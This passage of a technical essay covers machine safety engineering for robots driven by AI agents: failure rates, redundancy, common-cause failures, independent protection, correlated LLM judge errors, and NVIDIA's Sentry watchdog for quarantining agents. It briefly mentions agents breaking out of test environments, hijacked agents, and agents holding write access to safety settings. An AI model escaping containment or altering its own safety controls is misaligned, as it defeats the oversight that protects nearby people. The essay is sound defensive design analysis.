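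After a category 2 stop, the drive keeps resisting outside forces, and the safety function checks that the motor stays still. This suits short interruptions, since the robot holds its position and can resume quickly. Emergency stops use category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. Removing power can also create hazards, for instance when a motor is holding up a load.

### Safety functions for a machine that keeps moving

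Several safety functions allow motion within limits, because a robot that stopped whenever somebody came near would get little done in a busy warehouse. Drives can restrict a motor's position, direction, torque or speed. The speed function, called safely limited speed (SLS), measures the motor's speed and typically triggers a stop if it exceeds the limit.

SLS applies even when the navigation software chooses the speed or a faulty drive runs too fast, whereas the speed limit in ROSClaw's validator covered only the agent's direct commands. However, SLS measures the motor's speed, not the robot's movement over the floor, so if the robot slides down a wet ramp with its wheels locked, its measured speed is zero.

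Speed-and-separation monitoring also accounts for the robot's distance from people. A sensor built for safety use, often a laser scanner near floor level, measures how close the nearest person or object is. The safety controller lowers the permitted speed as that distance shrinks, and it stops the robot while there is still enough room to stop. The distance required depends on how fast the robot and the person are moving and how long the robot takes to react and brake.

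ROSClaw's optional obstacle check works on a similar principle but runs as ordinary software. In a safety function, the scanner, the logic and the connection to the drive must all meet limits on how often they may fail.

### Redundancy, diagnostics and proof tests

Engineers classify failures as dangerous or safe. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, as when a door contact stays closed after the door opens. It is safe if it stops the machine unnecessarily, as when the wire to that contact breaks.

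A channel is a path from sensor through logic to actuator that can carry out the safety function on its own. If a system has only one channel, a single dangerous failure removes the protection. A second channel can still stop the machine after the first fails, but the first fault must be detected before the second channel fails too. Redundant channels therefore need diagnostics, which are automatic tests and comparisons that detect faults.

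Diagnostic coverage, or DC, measures how good these tests are. Write $\lambda_D$ for the rate at which a part fails dangerously and $\lambda_{DD}$ for the rate of dangerous failures that the tests detect. Summing over the parts gives:

$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_D}$$

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. ISO 13849, the main international standard for safety controls on machines, rates coverage as low from 60%, medium from 90% and high from 99%. Anything below 60% counts as none. After detecting a failure, the system also has to bring the machine to a safe state before anybody gets hurt.

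Some faults stay hidden until the part has to act, such as a relay contact that has welded shut and can't open. Hauke and colleagues report that European test bodies want contacts that could fail this way tested at least once a month in the most demanding machine safety functions, and at least once a year in the next grade down.

Builders sometimes connect the switches of several doors in series to save cable, but this can also hide faults. Suppose one of the two contacts on door A sticks, and the controller detects the mismatch and blocks a restart. If a worker then opens and closes door B, both signals change correctly, and some controllers will clear the fault even though the contact on door A is still stuck. Hauke and colleagues call this masking and require designers to assume lower diagnostic coverage where it can occur.

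A proof test deliberately exercises the function to find faults that the automatic tests miss. The benefit is easy to estimate for a single channel. If it fails dangerously at a constant rate $\lambda$ and only a test every $T$ hours reveals the failure, the fraction of time for which the function is out of action is about:

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

If the switch on a rarely opened maintenance hatch fails dangerously at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour and is tested yearly, it has roughly a 1 in 11,400 chance of being broken when somebody opens the hatch. If the switch goes untested for 20 years, the average chance over that period is about 1 in 570.

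### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Two scales grade safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL), from 1 to 4. Lundteigen matches the two scales for machinery. The fourth column below converts each range of hourly failure rates into years of continuous operation.

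| Dangerous failures per hour | PL | SIL | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | a | none | 1 to 11 years |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | b | 1 | 11 to 38 years |
| $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | c | 1 | 38 to 114 years |
| $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d | 2 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e | 3 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | none | 4 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

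The 1,140-year figure is easier to understand for a fleet. Among 1,140 machines running continuously at a rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour, about one safety function would fail dangerously each year. That failure injures someone only if a person then needs the protection. IEC 61508 has a separate SIL scale for functions that act less than about once a year, based on the probability that they fail each time they have to act.

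Under ISO 13849, the required level depends on how severe an injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. An operator of the paper guillotine constantly puts their hands under a blade that could maim them and that they could not dodge, so Hauke and colleagues arrive at PL e. In Lundteigen's example, a circular saw sits behind a door that the operator occasionally opens to clear out shavings. The blade can kill, but it is clearly visible and the operator has room to step back, so PL d is enough.

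Designers may lower the requirement by one level if they can show that a hazardous event is unlikely. Hauke and colleagues mention the reliability of the ordinary controller as possible evidence, including how likely it is to start a motor by mistake. That reliability would be hard to show when the commands come from a learned model whose choices change with the wording of a prompt. An agent's good behavior in most tests therefore seems a poor reason to accept a weaker safety function.

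### Adding the failure rates

Because each link in the chain has to work, the rates of the links add up. Suppose that the door switch, with both its contacts, fails dangerously at $2 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, the safety logic at $1 \times 10^{-8}$ and the drive's STO at $5 \times 10^{-9}$. These are illustrative numbers, and each one already takes account of redundancy and testing inside that part. The total is:

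$$2 \times 10^{-8} + 1 \times 10^{-8} + 5 \times 10^{-9} = 3.5 \times 10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

This rate is about one dangerous failure in 3,300 years, well within the range for PL e. The switch contributes more than half of it, so a better drive would hardly lower it.

On a large machine, the calculated performance level (PL) depends on which parts the safety function is defined to include. Hauke and colleagues give the example of an emergency stop that halts 50 drives. With the illustrative rates above, and a button as reliable as the door switch, counting all 50 drives gives $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which is only PL d. But a person stands in one place, where most of the drives cannot reach them, so the handbook recommends counting only the drives that endanger somebody at the worst location. If there are three, the total falls to $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, or PL e.

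The rates also depend on use, since switches and contactors wear out. Manufacturers often state $B_{10D}$, the number of operations after which 10% of a component type has failed dangerously. With $n$ operations a year, the mean time to dangerous failure is:

$$MTTF_D = \frac{B_{10D}}{0.1 \times n}$$

Lundteigen calculates the mean time to dangerous failure for a contactor with a $B_{10D}$ of 2 million cycles. It is about 55,000 years if the saw's door opens once a day, but 57 years if the door opens once a minute for 16 hours a day. An agent that keeps triggering protective stops could wear out a contactor in much the same way.

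A total of $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ is not enough by itself for PL e, because ISO 13849 also limits the level according to the system's structure. The standard sorts structures into five Categories, which are unrelated to the three stop categories.

| Category | Structure | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|
| B | One channel of suitable parts | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | d |
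| 3 | A single fault does not disable the function, and tests detect some faults | e |
| 4 | As Category 3, but with high coverage and protection against undetected faults building up | e |

The limits stop designers from relying too much on favorable component data. Outside Category 4, the standard credits a channel with at most 100 years between dangerous failures, whatever the manufacturer claims. For a single untested channel, that limit corresponds to $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour, which is PL c. Even with a figure of 55,000 years, Lundteigen's contactor could not reach PL e without a second channel.

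The designers also have to show that one event, such as a voltage surge, is unlikely to disable both channels. They must also deal with systematic failures, which come from mistakes in the specification, software or installation rather than from parts wearing out. If somebody programs a speed limit of 2 metres per second instead of 0.2, both channels will enforce the wrong limit every time. Such a mistake has no meaningful hourly rate, so the standard requires reviews, testing and a controlled development process instead. For a function that depends heavily on software, the hourly band is probably the least informative part of the rating.

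### What an interlock does not detect

An interlock responds to what its sensor measures, which can differ from the condition that matters. A closed door doesn't prove that the cell is empty, so somebody has to check before pressing reset. A light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams, doesn't protect against debris flying out of the machine. Hauke and colleagues use this example to explain that engineers have to choose each safety function for a specific hazard. An arm in a closed cell could mix the wrong two chemicals without tripping any interlock if nobody had foreseen that hazard and fitted a sensor for it.

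Interlocks also have no information about what the user asked for. The safety functions on the hospital robot in Chepuri and Srivastava's example will let it go to the wrong nurse station if it drives slowly and keeps clear of people, and will stop it on the way to the right one if a nurse steps into its path. Both outcomes are correct for a safety controller, whose job is to prevent injury from the robot's motion. A patient who doesn't get the medicine may still be harmed, but door switches and scanners can't detect that.

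### How often people defeat safeguards

The ratings assume that the interlock is in use, but people often defeat interlocks, for instance by fixing a spare actuator to a door switch so that the controller registers a closed door. The best recent evidence is *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers. It reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, including 10% on which they were defeated permanently, which put even people who didn't know about it at risk.

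Respondents reported that movable guards, such as interlocked doors, were defeated the most. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people defeated these guards frequently or permanently, compared with 14.9% for devices such as light barriers and pressure mats, which get in the way less. People most often defeated safeguards while finding and clearing faults, which 63.3% named, followed by setup and repair. These jobs often require a technician to watch the moving machine up close, which a simple door interlock prevents.

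About half of the respondents said that a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, an estimated 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident, compared with 17.9%. The difference in accident reports is a correlation, and companies with lax managers may be more dangerous in other ways too. In some cases the manufacturer's own fitters had shown staff how to defeat the safeguard.

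These numbers are all estimates by respondents, whom the survey recruited partly through trade fairs and social media. People who worry about defeated safeguards may have been more likely to answer. Even if the true share of machines with defeated safeguards were half as large, it would be far above the failure rates that engineers calculate for the hardware. A safety function with a dangerous failure rate of $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour gives no protection on a machine where somebody has taped over the sensor.

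It is unclear whether safeguards are defeated less often than before. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, consulted about 1,000 safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. According to a DGUV notice, the experts estimated that safeguards were defeated on 37% or more of stationary industrial machines. Most respondents in the newer survey believed that defeat had become less common, but their estimate for wood and metalworking companies was 39.6%. The two surveys may not have measured the same thing, because the later report describes the older result as a share of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The injuries are less well documented. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item, attributes roughly 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal, to defeated safeguards.

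Better operating modes can remove much of the motive for disabling an interlock. A machine might let a technician watch a fault happen with the door open, provided that safely-limited speed (SLS) keeps the machine slow and it moves only while the technician holds down a switch.

An agent could give staff a new motive to defeat the safeguard. If it repeatedly drives a robot towards people and the safety controller stops the robot each time, staff will lose working time and may start looking for ways around the scanner. The survey is too old to show whether this happens with AI agents, but the pressure would be the same. A policy layer that rejects such commands early could reduce that pressure by preventing unnecessary stops.

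## What makes a safety controller independent

A safety controller protects people from a faulty or hijacked agent only if it keeps working when the agent's software goes wrong. Engineers call this property independence, and a design can lose it in two ways. The agent's software might disable the protection directly, for instance by overwriting a speed limit in the safety controller's settings. Or a single event, such as a voltage surge, might disable both systems at once, which is called a common-cause failure.

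Two systems can share parts and still be independent in this sense. For example, a robot's ordinary controller and its safe torque off (STO) function act through the same motor drive, but the ordinary software cannot override STO. Even a shared power supply can be harmless if the robot is safe when stationary, because a power cut stops the motors along with the safety controller. A shared part is dangerous when its failure disables the protection but leaves the machine moving.

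### Questions an engineer can test

Engineers can check for that case one part at a time. The table uses the warehouse robot from earlier sections.

| Question | How the robot could fail | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Do both systems use the same sensor? | The only laser scanner freezes, so navigation and the protective stop both miss a person | Freeze the scanner's output while the robot drives |
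| The same processor? | A stalled navigation program holds up the stop logic | Overload the processor and measure the stopping time |
| The same power supply? | A voltage dip resets the safety logic but not the motors | Lower the supply voltage in steps |
| The same network? | Camera traffic delays the stop message | Flood the network and trigger a stop |
| The same code? | Both systems call one faulty function that computes distance | List the shared libraries and check their results another way |
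| The same final element? | The stop is only a request to the drive's ordinary software | Crash that software and trigger a stop |
| Can the commanding software change the safety settings? | The agent has an account that can raise the speed limit | Try to write to the settings from every account the agent can use |
| Can it suppress or delay the stop? | A maintenance command mutes the scanner | Send every available command during a stop |
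| Do both designs rest on the same mistaken assumption? | Both use the braking distance of an empty robot | Measure braking with the heaviest load |

Shared assumptions are the hardest dependency to test for, because somebody has to think of the assumption first. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 centimetres. If a heavy load halves the deceleration, it needs 50 centimetres. If the navigation software and the safety controller both use the 25-centimetre figure from the same data sheet, both will brake too late, and separate scanners and processors won't prevent the collision.

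Write access to safety controllers may become harder to rule out as agents take on engineering work. In December, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration in which an agent writes code for programmable logic controllers, the computers that run much of the equipment in factories. The agent works inside OpenShell, an NVIDIA program that gives it only the access its task requires. The announcement does not mention safety programs, but engineers write those for Rockwell's safety controllers in the same tool, Studio 5000. A factory would therefore need to lock the safety program and exclude it from the agent's permissions. Separate hardware isn't enough, because attackers have reached safety controllers over networks.

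### Separating control from protection

Chemical plants and refineries have dealt with this problem for decades. An ordinary control system keeps temperatures, pressures and liquid levels where the operators want them, and a safety system shuts the process down if control fails. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety systems, requires the two to be separate enough that the control system cannot compromise the safety system, unless the whole control system is also built to the safety standard, which is rarely practical.

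Suppose a controller fills a tank using a level gauge, and the gauge sticks at 60%. The controller keeps pumping because the gauge never reads full. If the overflow protection uses the same gauge, it also reads 60%, so the fault that causes the overflow also disables the protection against it. IEC 61511 forbids designers to share a device this way unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

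The standard also gives criteria for an independent protection layer, meaning a safeguard that engineers may count separately when they estimate risk. The layer must be designed for a specific hazardous event and work regardless of what started the event or whether other layers have failed. It must be dependable enough to reduce the risk at least tenfold, and people must be able to test and audit it.

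Under these criteria, a safeguard can be independent of one starting event but not another. If a language model requests 1.5 metres per second, ROSClaw's validator can still reject the command, because the model's mistake does not affect the validator's check. If the computer running the validator crashes, the robot may continue at its last commanded speed, and the validator can no longer intervene.

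Under IEC 61511, designers can credit an ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, however good the system is. The standard does not cover robots, but similar caution seems reasonable for a policy layer that runs as ordinary software.

### Why a second channel helps less than it should

Suppose that each of two redundant channels fails dangerously at a rate $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour and that only a yearly test, every $T = 8{,}760$ hours, reveals the failure. At $t$ hours after a test, the probability that one channel has failed is about $\lambda t$. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both have failed is $(\lambda t)^2$, and its average over the year is:

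$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-5}$$

A single channel would be out of action for a fraction $\lambda T/2 = 4.4 \times 10^{-3}$ of the time, so the second channel seems to reduce the time without protection by a factor of about 170.

This result is too good, because some causes disable both channels. Water might get into the cabinet that houses them, or a technician might miscalibrate both on the same afternoon. The beta-factor model treats a share $\beta$ of each channel's dangerous failures as common to both. Those failures behave like failures of a single channel, because the duplicate fails at the same moment. With a share of 5%, they contribute:

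$$\frac{\beta \lambda T}{2} = \frac{0.05 \times 10^{-6} \times 8{,}760}{2} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is more than eight times the contribution from independent double failures. The table adds the two contributions for several values of $\beta$.

| Common-cause share $\beta$ | Fraction of time without protection | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 170 times |
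| 2% | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 39 times |
| 5% | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 18 times |
| 10% | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | 9 times |

A third identical channel would reduce independent failures of all channels to about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, but in this simple model the common-cause term would stay at $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$. The money would be better spent on removing shared causes, for example by routing the cables separately or using two different kinds of sensor. ISO 13849, the machinery standard, awards points for such measures and requires two-channel designs to score at least 65 out of 100. Its simplified calculation then assumes a common-cause share of 2%. That share rests on engineering judgement about the design, so it is much less certain than a relay failure rate measured over millions of switching cycles in a laboratory.

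### Programs that fail on the same inputs

For software bugs, the common-cause share of two identical copies is close to 100%, because both run the same faulty code on the same input. Some engineers therefore proposed that separate teams each write a program from the same specification. They hoped the programs would rarely be wrong at the same time, so that a majority vote would hide most mistakes.

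Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Every version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases.

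Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. Two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, because the specification was clear on both points. Students at different universities also shared faults, so it didn't help much that they had never met.

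The experiment used one fairly small program. The researchers concluded that engineers cannot calculate the benefit of multiple versions by assuming that the versions fail independently, but not that multiple versions are useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Models from several companies produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

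Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a trio would have averaged roughly 0.3 failures. Voting therefore made the programs about three times as reliable, compared with more than a thousand times if their failures had been independent. A robot maker that has coding agents write both its control software and the checks on that software should expect some of the same mistakes in both.

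### A second language model as judge

A policy layer may also use one language model to check another. In RoboGuard's tests, GPT-4o was both the agent and the model that wrote the safety specification. Using a model from another company may add less independence than one might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would choose the same one a third of the time. When two of the tested models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

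A judge model fails when it makes the same mistake as the agent, because it then approves the wrong answer. If it makes a different mistake, it will at least disagree, and somebody may investigate. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models related to the judge.

The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, so the percentages don't carry over to robot commands. MMLU's answer key also contains some errors. Where the key is wrong, two good models can both answer correctly and be marked wrong. That could explain part of the correlation among accurate models, though probably not all of it.

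A second model may still be useful in a policy layer. But if an agent and a judge each miss 5% of dangerous situations, the pair misses 0.25% only if their misses are independent. If both miss the same situations, the pair misses 5%. A builder has to measure the pair together to find its actual miss rate.

### Therac-25

With Clark Turner, Leveson also investigated one of the best-known cases of software replacing hardware protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reconstructs the case from official records and correspondence. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died of their injuries.

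The Therac-25 radiation therapy machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target, it hit the patient directly. The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks against such errors. The manufacturer left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

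In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed changes made during that time. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180 and died five months later.

The Therac-20 had the same software bug as the Therac-25. Students learning to use a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago often blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers by entering unusual settings, but nobody received an overdose. After the Therac-25 accidents in Texas, a physicist at the university traced the problem to the shared bug. It was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because the machine's protective hardware circuits did not depend on the software. This is unusually direct evidence for independent protection,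 because the same bug occurred on machines with and without it.

The manufacturer's safety analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at $10^{-11}$. Leveson and Turner found no justification for the number. The eventual corrections included a separate hardware circuit that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

### The Uber test car

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Unlike the Therac-25, the car already had a separate safety system, but Uber had disabled it.

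In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The Board also criticised Uber's safety management and reconstructed what the software did.

Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It repeatedly reclassified her, for example from a vehicle to a bicycle, and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to limit the effect of false alarms, and the car travelled about 19 metres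 in that second.

The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking system, which used separate sensors and was designed by a different team. Uber disabled this system whenever its own computer was driving. Uber said that the Volvo's radar could interfere with the radars it had added, and that the brake module had no way to choose between braking commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results deserve some caution because Volvo was simulating its own product, but even a much weaker result would have mattered, since the actual impact speed was 39 miles per hour.

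The design fails the question about suppression because turning on the computer driver turned off the Volvo system, which would have looked largely independent from a list of its parts. Uber's two reasons concerned the radio band and the brakes, which the two systems shared. After the crash, Uber changed its design so that Volvo's braking stayed active under computer control, which suggests that the conflict could have been solved earlier.

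### NVIDIA's Sentry

AI companies now also describe protections for digital systems as independent. On 28 September 2026, NVIDIA announced a platform that combines OpenShell with Sentry, a watchdog on separate hardware. In a technical post, NVIDIA (2026) argued that recent cases of agents breaking out of test environments showed the need for independent security controls.

OpenShell is a policy layer for an agent's access to computers. Infosecurity Magazine explains that it runs the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a supervisor program checks every outgoing request. Sentry runs on a data processing unit, a separate processor that handles network traffic. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* reports that in one of NVIDIA's server designs this processor sits between the agent and its language model. NVIDIA says Sentry inspects the agent's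 requests and the responses, and can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its software boundary.

By NVIDIA's description, Sentry is substantially independent of the agent, but outsiders still need to test it. It has its own processor, which agents cannot reach, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch*, so they shouldn't be able to change its settings. Its position on the network also lets it cut off an agent without the agent's cooperation. Its independence is less clear in other respects. If an administrator gives OpenShell and Sentry the same mistaken permission, for example, both may allow the same harmful request. HotHardware also notes that NVIDIA has published few details of how the containment works.

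However, Sentry is not a safety function for a robot, because it has no sensor that detects a person near the machine and no final element that removes power from a motor. If an agent sends the warehouse robot to a position 30 metres away and Sentry quarantines the agent a moment later, the robot could keep driving at 1 metre per second for another 30 seconds, because the navigation software already has its goal. Nothing would trigger Sentry if the agent stayed within its digital permissions while sending the robot towards a person.

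An engineer could connect Sentry's quarantine signal to a protective stop. The signal would then be one input to a safety function, and the whole chain from the watchdog to the motor would need to be assessed. According to NVIDIA, robotics companies including Figure and Skild AI are building with OpenShell. OpenShell could limit what their agents can reach, but their robots would still need safety controllers.

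### When both systems need the same cameras

Robot makers can object that full independence costs too much. A humanoid that works among people already carries expensive cameras and a powerful computer, and a second set would add weight, heat and cost. Some suppliers are moving towards designs in which AI and safety functions share hardware. In June, NVIDIA (2026) introduced Halos for Robotics, which it describes as a system that "unifies AI compute and safety". Agility, which makes humanoids for warehouses and factories, was its first user.

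The process industry's rule lets designers share a device between control and protection if they analyse what happens when it fails, but sharing can greatly increase the risk. Suppose that a camera fault makes a robot drive towards somebody once in ten years. A separate two-channel protection with a 5% common-cause share would be out of action $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ of the time, so it would miss about one such event in 41,000 robot-years. If the protection uses the same camera, it works only when its diagnostics detect the fault in time. With 99% coverage, it would miss one event in 1,000 robot-years. At these illustrative rates, sharing the camera makes the protection about 40 times more likely to miss the event, even with very good diagnostics.

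Designers can recover some of the loss without duplicating everything. They can send the raw images directly to the safety controller, so the agent's software cannot alter or delay them. The safety controller can also check that each image is new and that nothing covers the lens. Car makers accept a similar compromise when they run some levels of monitoring on the same processor as the control software.

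A separate sensor may also be cheaper than the objection implies, because the safety function is often much simpler than the agent's task. The agent needs detailed images to tell pallet 7 from pallet 8, but a protective stop only requires detecting that something is within a certain distance, which a laser scanner or contact-sensitive bumper can do without recognising the object.

The objection is more serious when a machine's safety depends on recognising what it sees. A humanoid that hands tools to a worker cannot stop whenever something comes within reach. NVIDIA's Halos design can add cameras outside the robot, which give a second view and are unaffected by a dirty lens on the robot. But if both sets of cameras feed the same perception model, the model may still miss a person in an unusual pose in both views.

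## Why an approved command may still be unsafe

A policy layer that gets its information about the room from the same perception model would also miss that person. It could then approve a movement through the space where the person is standing without breaking any of its own rules.

An approval certifies only that the rules permit the command, as described, in the estimated state at time $t$. Physical safety depends on what the machine and its surroundings do afterwards. Write $x(u)$ for their true state at time $u$, $T$ for the time when the motion ends, and $H$ for the set of states in which the risk of injury is unacceptable. The motion is safe if

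$$x(u) \notin H \quad \text{for every } u \text{ from } t \text{ to } T$$

An approval can be correct while this condition fails, even if most approved commands are harmless. This can happen in any of six ways, so a designer has to deal with all of them.

### The estimate can be wrong

A robot can drive on a false picture of its surroundings without crashing its software or raising an error. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, calls this a silent failure. He is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His paper is a literature review without experiments, but readers can check its definition and arithmetic for themselves. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

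$$F = \mathbb{1}[\text{approved}] \times \mathbb{1}[M = 0 \ \text{or} \ V = 0]$$

$F$ is 1 when a silent failure occurs. $M$ is 1 if the same rules would also have permitted the action in the true state, and $V$ is 1 if the evidence was good enough to act on. A robot that takes a blind corner at full speed and meets nobody has still failed, because it had no good evidence that the corner was clear. Counting this as a failure seems right, since counting only collisions would miss unsafe actions that caused no harm by luck.

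However, the definition does not cover bad rules, because $M$ applies the layer's own rules to the true state and stays at 1 even when they are unsafe. If a rule permits 2 metres per second beside an occupied workbench, the robot can injure somebody there, and this would not be a silent failure under the definition.

Or's example is a warehouse robot with the instruction "move to the target pallet". It travels at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $\tau$ and brakes at a deceleration $a$. With a safety margin $m$, the distance it needs is:

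$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the robot needs $0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95$ metres of clear floor to stop. Something blocks its view, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres. The policy layer should refuse the command or slow the robot to about 1.04 metres per second, the highest speed at which it needs no more than 0.8 metres.

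Without the margin, the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop, so it would probably stop 5 centimetres short of a stationary object at the edge of its view. The approval is still wrong, because 5 centimetres leaves almost no room for a slightly worn brake or a moving object.

An unsafe command can be approved even when everyone behaves normally. Suppose the stored map is out of date and shows 3 metres of free aisle, and the agent proposes a shortcut through that aisle. A filter for malicious instructions passes the request because fetching a pallet isn't malicious. The stopping-distance rule also passes it because 3 metres is far more than 0.95 metres. Both checks work correctly on the information they receive, but neither tests whether the map is still accurate.

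Accurate sensor readings can also lead to false estimates. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the hazard analysis method System-Theoretic Process Analysis, describes an aircraft's automatic brake controller. The wheels may briefly stop turning during anti-skid braking. The sensors correctly report zero wheel speed, but the controller then registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't brake. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air because its data wrongly indicate a landing.

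Chepuri and Srivastava list the state estimator among the components that AuthGuard-R has to trust. They warn that the complete system can fail if the estimator confuses two rooms, even if the signature is secure.

A careful designer could allow for error by checking the command against every state that the robot might plausibly be in. Write $U$ for that set of states, and let $c_k(a, s) \le 0$ mean that action $a$ satisfies constraint $k$ in state $s$. Or gives the condition for a conservative approval as:

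$$\max_{s \in U} \; \max_{k} \; c_k(a, s) \le 0$$

If the robot estimates 1.2 metres of clear floor and could be wrong by 0.2 metres, the worst case is 1.0 metre and the command passes. If it could be wrong by 0.4 metres, the worst case is 0.8 metres and the command fails. Checking the worst case instead of the estimate alone would prevent many silent failures.

However, this works only if the true state lies inside $U$, and the same software usually produces both the estimate and the width of $U$. The outdated map may give 3 metres with a stated error of 5 centimetres, because it precisely records how the aisle looked yesterday. The designer can widen $U$ as the map ages, but this doesn't account for errors that nobody has anticipated. If $U$ includes a person behind every obstruction, the layer will refuse nearly all useful movement.

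### The world changes after the check

Even a perfect estimate is out of date by the time the robot moves. Suppose the same robot is already travelling at 1.2 metres per second and the readings behind its approval are two seconds old, about the length of one model turn in ROSClaw. The robot has covered 2.4 metres since the sensors took those readings, so it needed $0.95 + 2.40 = 3.35$ metres of clear floor at that time.

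People also move while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot takes 0.25 seconds to react to a fresh reading and 0.75 seconds to brake. In that second, a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres. If the reading is already two seconds old, the person covers 4.5 metres between the reading and the robot stopping.

| Age of the readings | Clear distance needed, stationary object (m) | Clear distance needed, person approaching (m) |
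|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.95 | 2.45 |
| 2 seconds | 3.35 | 7.85 |

We can use the same numbers to calculate how long an approval remains valid. If the sensors measured 3 metres of clear floor, an approval to continue at 1.2 metres per second is valid for $(3 - 0.95)/1.2 \approx 1.7$ seconds when the obstacle is a pallet. When the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot, the gap closes at 2.7 metres per second and the approval is valid for $(3 - 2.45)/2.7 \approx 0.2$ seconds. The policy layer approves a navigation goal once, but the robot can take minutes to carry it out.

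AuthGuard-R's missions already put an expiry time on the approval, but this does not ensure that an approved command stays safe. In Chepuri and Srivastava's hospital example, the operator wants the medicine delivered by 14:30, and the permission lasts until then. That deadline is unrelated to how quickly the corridor can change. To protect people, the approval would have to expire within a fraction of a second, which in practice means checking repeatedly while the robot moves.

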